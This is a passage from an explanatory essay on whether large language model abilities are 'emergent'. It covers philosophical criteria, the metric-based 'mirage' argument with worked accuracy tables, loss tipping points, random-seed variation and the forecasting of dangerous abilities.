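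Yet researchers can largely trace this ability, so by Lewes's test of traceability it is not an emergent. It is not a resultant either, because it is not the sum of the heads' separate effects. Lewes had no term for such cases, which include the expansion of copper. His test of kind gives no clear answer, because the heads are built alike but have learned different things. In Mill's terms, the case resembles the reservoir, because the heads follow the same arithmetic together as apart, even though their separate effects do not add up.

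The replacement experiment does not explain why the patterns appear so suddenly. To find out, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with a known solution. The network receives a row of 16 random zeros and ones and has to produce a second row, in which each cell is 1 if an odd number of three particular cells in the first row are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that uses only two of the three cells does no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. In one drop that they examined closely, two attention heads had together learned to attend to the right cells for one position. When they nudged the attention towards the correct cells from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

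The language experiments cover models below one billion parameters and elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the finding extends to larger models and harder abilities. Even repetition varies more across strings than the two heads suggest. Different strings became solvable at different points in training. In the 410-million-parameter models, two strings shared an average of only 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

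### Does a sudden rise make an ability emergent?

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, hold that a system shows emergence when it reorganizes so that a new, much shorter description predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without following individual molecules. By this standard, emergence does not require an abrupt change, and an abrupt change is not enough to show it. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing piece, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence.

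The objection is sound against using score curves as proof. A curve records what a model does at each size, and a network that had reorganized itself could produce the same curve as one that had merely stored more examples. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network, and they consider the existing evidence incomplete. One possible example they give is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. A later study described that representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make it much less of a simplification.

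The repetition task partly meets their standard. The description "one head marks the previous token and another copies" is far shorter than a list of millions of parameters, and changing the heads changes the behaviour. But the experiment kept all the older copy's other parameters in place, so it did not show that the short description predicts the behaviour without them.

This standard also reverses Lewes's. For Lewes, an effect stops being an emergent once somebody can trace it, whereas Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only once somebody has found a compact mechanism behind it. The discovery of the two heads therefore counts against emergence in Lewes's sense and in favour of it in theirs.

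The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the word "emergent" but agrees that neither scale nor a sudden jump should define it. He suggests imagining that people had only ever built large models. They could not have noticed that small ones lack an ability, so they could not have applied Wei and colleagues' definition, yet the ability would have the same causes.

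Havlík finds those causes in how simple units interact. Neural networks are nonlinear, and he stresses that their layers would otherwise collapse into one. A common kind of unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Inputs of 3 and −1 produce 3 and 0 when given separately, for a total of 3, but they produce 2 when added together first. Havlík also cites a finding that changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome of training as much as starting again from new random values. He concludes that nobody can derive a model's abilities from its individual neurons, and that we can find out what a network will learn only by training it. This view is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

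This is plausible as a claim about forecasting. But Havlík also maintains that one cannot work back from an ability to the neurons responsible, and the repetition task is at least a partial counterexample, since researchers started from an ability and found parts of the network that produce it. His criterion also faces the old complaint that emergence would be everywhere. If an ability is emergent because the whole network has it and no single neuron does, then recognizing a cat qualifies as much as five-digit addition, and so does any ability that improves smoothly.

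CSET accepts that, in a looser sense of "emergent", every ability of a trained network is emergent, because programmers design the network's structure and training procedure but nobody writes in the abilities. Used this way, the word distinguishes trained systems from cars and conventional software, but it can't distinguish one ability of a language model from another.

Krakauer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They regard extensive training as a way of programming a system, and they consider the case for calling an ability emergent weaker the more the ability owes to the training text. The disagreement is about whether training counts as design. Nobody wrote rules for addition into GPT-3, but web text contains sums, and a model that predicts their answers correctly has a lower loss.

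## Whether the sudden jumps come from the way ability is measured

Researchers identified emergent abilities from jumps in test scores. A score depends on the model's answers and on the *metric*, the rule that turns those answers into a number. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the metric and that the answers themselves improve gradually as models grow.

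### From smooth errors to a sudden score

The argument begins with the loss, which falls smoothly as models get larger. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, p rises smoothly too. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss equal (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises towards 1 as N grows. The argument works with any formula in which the loss falls smoothly and predictably.

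Many tests, however, give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient metric counts the wrong tokens, and its expected value is L × (1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Probability of each right token | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
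|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first two improvements in the table each remove one wrong token, but the first raises accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second by 42. The curve bends more sharply for longer answers. With 20 tokens, accuracy is only 0.12 when p is 0.9, but 0.82 when p is 0.99.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the exact probability that the whole answer is right if each is the probability of that token being right given that the earlier ones are, but these probabilities differ from token to token.

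Other metrics apply a threshold. A multiple-choice test usually gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so a close second earns nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score changes gradually with scale and the test measures only how often it exceeds a fixed level. The measured result jumps if the scores for most questions cross that level at about the same model size, but it rises gradually if easy questions cross early and hard ones late.

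Small tests add to the effect because a model that rarely succeeds may score zero. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one five-token answer in 400 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero nearly four times out of five and appear to lack the ability altogether. If all this is right, the jump comes from the metric, and scoring the same answers differently should remove it.

### Rescoring the same answers

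Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of an emergent ability. They had four models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the right answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

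Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, its answer has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the accuracy results look smooth partly because the plot has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. Both objections are fair, but neither undermines the narrower finding that the smaller models were already getting more digits right while their accuracy stayed near zero.

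The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. If the jumps came from the models themselves, one would expect them to appear under most reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. That count depends on their cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, the total rise in score had to be more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. For models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, that ratio would be only 8.5.

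Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities avoids this problem and gives a similar result. Its cases involve only four metrics, and more than 92% of them use either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. That share may partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that, with so many combinations of test, metric and model family, some would show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures of 220 tests, 40 metrics and 10 families give 88,000.

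In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The researchers got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified a whole group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

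Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer as saying that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious, and its limitations section says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Sums, products and gaps

The only parts in Schaeffer's argument are the tokens of an answer, and whether their effects add up depends on the measure. The experiments did not separate a model into parts and compare what the parts do alone with what they do together, so they do not answer Mill's question about joint effects, though Schaeffer's remark sounds like an answer.

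Suppose an answer has two tokens and the model gets each right with probability 0.5. Further training could raise either probability, or both, to 0.9.

| Improvement | Accuracy | Logarithm of accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.0 |
| One token | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.6 |
| Both tokens | 0.81 | −0.21 | 0.2 |

Improving one token adds 0.20 to accuracy. Improving both adds 0.56, more than 0.20 + 0.20, so the composition of causes fails on this measure. The principle does hold for the expected number of wrong tokens, which falls by 0.4 with each improvement, and for the logarithm of accuracy, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The columns describe the same model, so the failure to add up in the accuracy column is not a sign of a new law.

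Some rescalings, such as the logarithm, are continuous and strictly increasing. A suitable rescaling of this kind can turn any continuous, steadily rising curve into a straight line, however steep the curve. A curve that looks smooth on some scale is therefore weak evidence against emergence, unless there is an independent reason to use that scale.

But no such rescaling can close a true gap. If accuracy jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 and no intermediate model size gives a value in between, its logarithm also jumps, from −2.3 to −0.2. Telling a gap from a steep rise requires training models of intermediate sizes. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the results fit either a gap or a steep rise.

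Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarize, had far more data points. They covered 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. However, the models came from many developers and were trained differently, so the pooled curve could be gradual even if each family improved suddenly at a different size.

### A smooth loss that gives no warning

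Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved with model size even among smaller models whose scores stayed near chance. They therefore accepted that a model can improve without its score rising. But they could not tell from the loss at what size the score would start to rise.

They also examined the probabilities of the wrong answers on three of these tasks, which were multiple-choice. Right and wrong answers both became more probable as models grew, until at a certain size the two diverged and accuracy began to rise. They attribute the shared increase to larger models assigning fewer extreme probabilities, which improves the average loss for both right and wrong answers. Much of the smooth improvement therefore did not come from models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

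Wei and colleagues also found jumps on three text-generation tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares short word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, BLEU multiplies its scores for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence.

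Another reply is that the metric does produce the jump, but that this doesn't make the jump an illusion. A partly correct answer can be useless, like a password with one wrong character. Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible metric for unscrambling a word. The first model in the five-token table gets the whole answer right 3% of the time and the last 95% of the time, which is a real difference to someone who needs the whole answer. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that the best metric may depend on what people want.

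Whether emergent abilities can be predicted remains in dispute. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's first reason for interest in emergence is that people cannot easily predict it from the scores of smaller models. Using a smoother measure solves this problem only if extrapolating it correctly forecasts the score that matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports some success. In an earlier project called DataDecide, measures based on the probability of the right answer made five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target computation. But that project predicted which of two sets of training text would give the better model, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear. A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer and other colleagues published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities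 of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

### A tipping point on continuous metrics

The mirage argument also predicts that a continuous metric will improve steadily from the start. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found cases where it does not. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths word problems), models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Performance then climbed, and models of different sizes followed the same curve.

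Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the tipping point remained. The first was the probability the model gave the right option. The second was the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct one. Lower scores are better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to remove jumps from the results of Google's LaMDA models.

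The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. If there are four options and each is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 has a better score, 0.75, although it knows no more about the answers. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge of the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the published LaMDA scores are divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on those tasks.

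This is good evidence against the claim that a continuous metric always reveals steady progress. The curve's slope changes abruptly at the tipping point, but performance doesn't jump; it "gradually climbs" from there, as Du and colleagues put it. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenization, because losses on different text are not comparable.

### Many training runs at each size

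Nearly all these studies trained one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

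Such a split can produce a jump even if the chance of success changes slowly. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds might place the jump elsewhere. In the addition experiment, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was a minimum size below which no network succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

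Zhao and colleagues then checked whether an all-or-nothing metric had caused the split. They replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously, and still found the two groups.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news text mixed with varying proportions of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 80 runs for each proportion. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or better. The loss on the questions also formed separate groups at 10%, but the loss on the training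 text did not.

A score near zero on a four-option test is worse than guessing, so the model must not have answered in the required form. The split was therefore mostly between runs that had relearned the format and runs that had not, and relearning a format is a modest ability for a model that had already had its main training. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that a continuous metric will make each individual model's progress look smooth. It also contradicts the idea that an ability appears at one fixed model size, as did the varying success of small models on the repetition task.

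### What this means for forecasting dangerous abilities

*Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. Most of this evidence concerns changes during training, so it does not directly refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote about differences between models of different sizes. Barez and colleagues leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

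They also describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads slowly learned to continue repeated patterns. The heads' contributions were largely additive, yet their combined effect on performance appeared suddenly. A sudden rise can therefore come from gradual changes in parts whose effects add up, and looking for one part that changed abruptly would miss the cause.

The dispute matters for safety because developers want to know whether their next model will be able to do something dangerous, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence arrives, people should be able to see it coming. Even with a smooth underlying trend, evaluators would need to know which ability to look for, have a continuous measure of it, and run enough trials to detect a low rate of success. A model that succeeds 3% of the time, as in the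 first row of the five-token table, has about a one in five chance of failing all 50 attempts in a test, and two rows down the success rate is 59%.

Random seeds add another uncertainty, because a developer usually trains a large model only once. The seed may matter less in ordinary training than in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Barez and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and others (2025) in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

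To forecast an ability, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on the relevant task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. From the size of that shift, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without the extra training. Other researchers look for mechanisms that form inside a network before its behaviour changes. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for such early signs is retrospective, because researchers identified the mechanism in a finished model and then searched for it in copies saved earlier in training.
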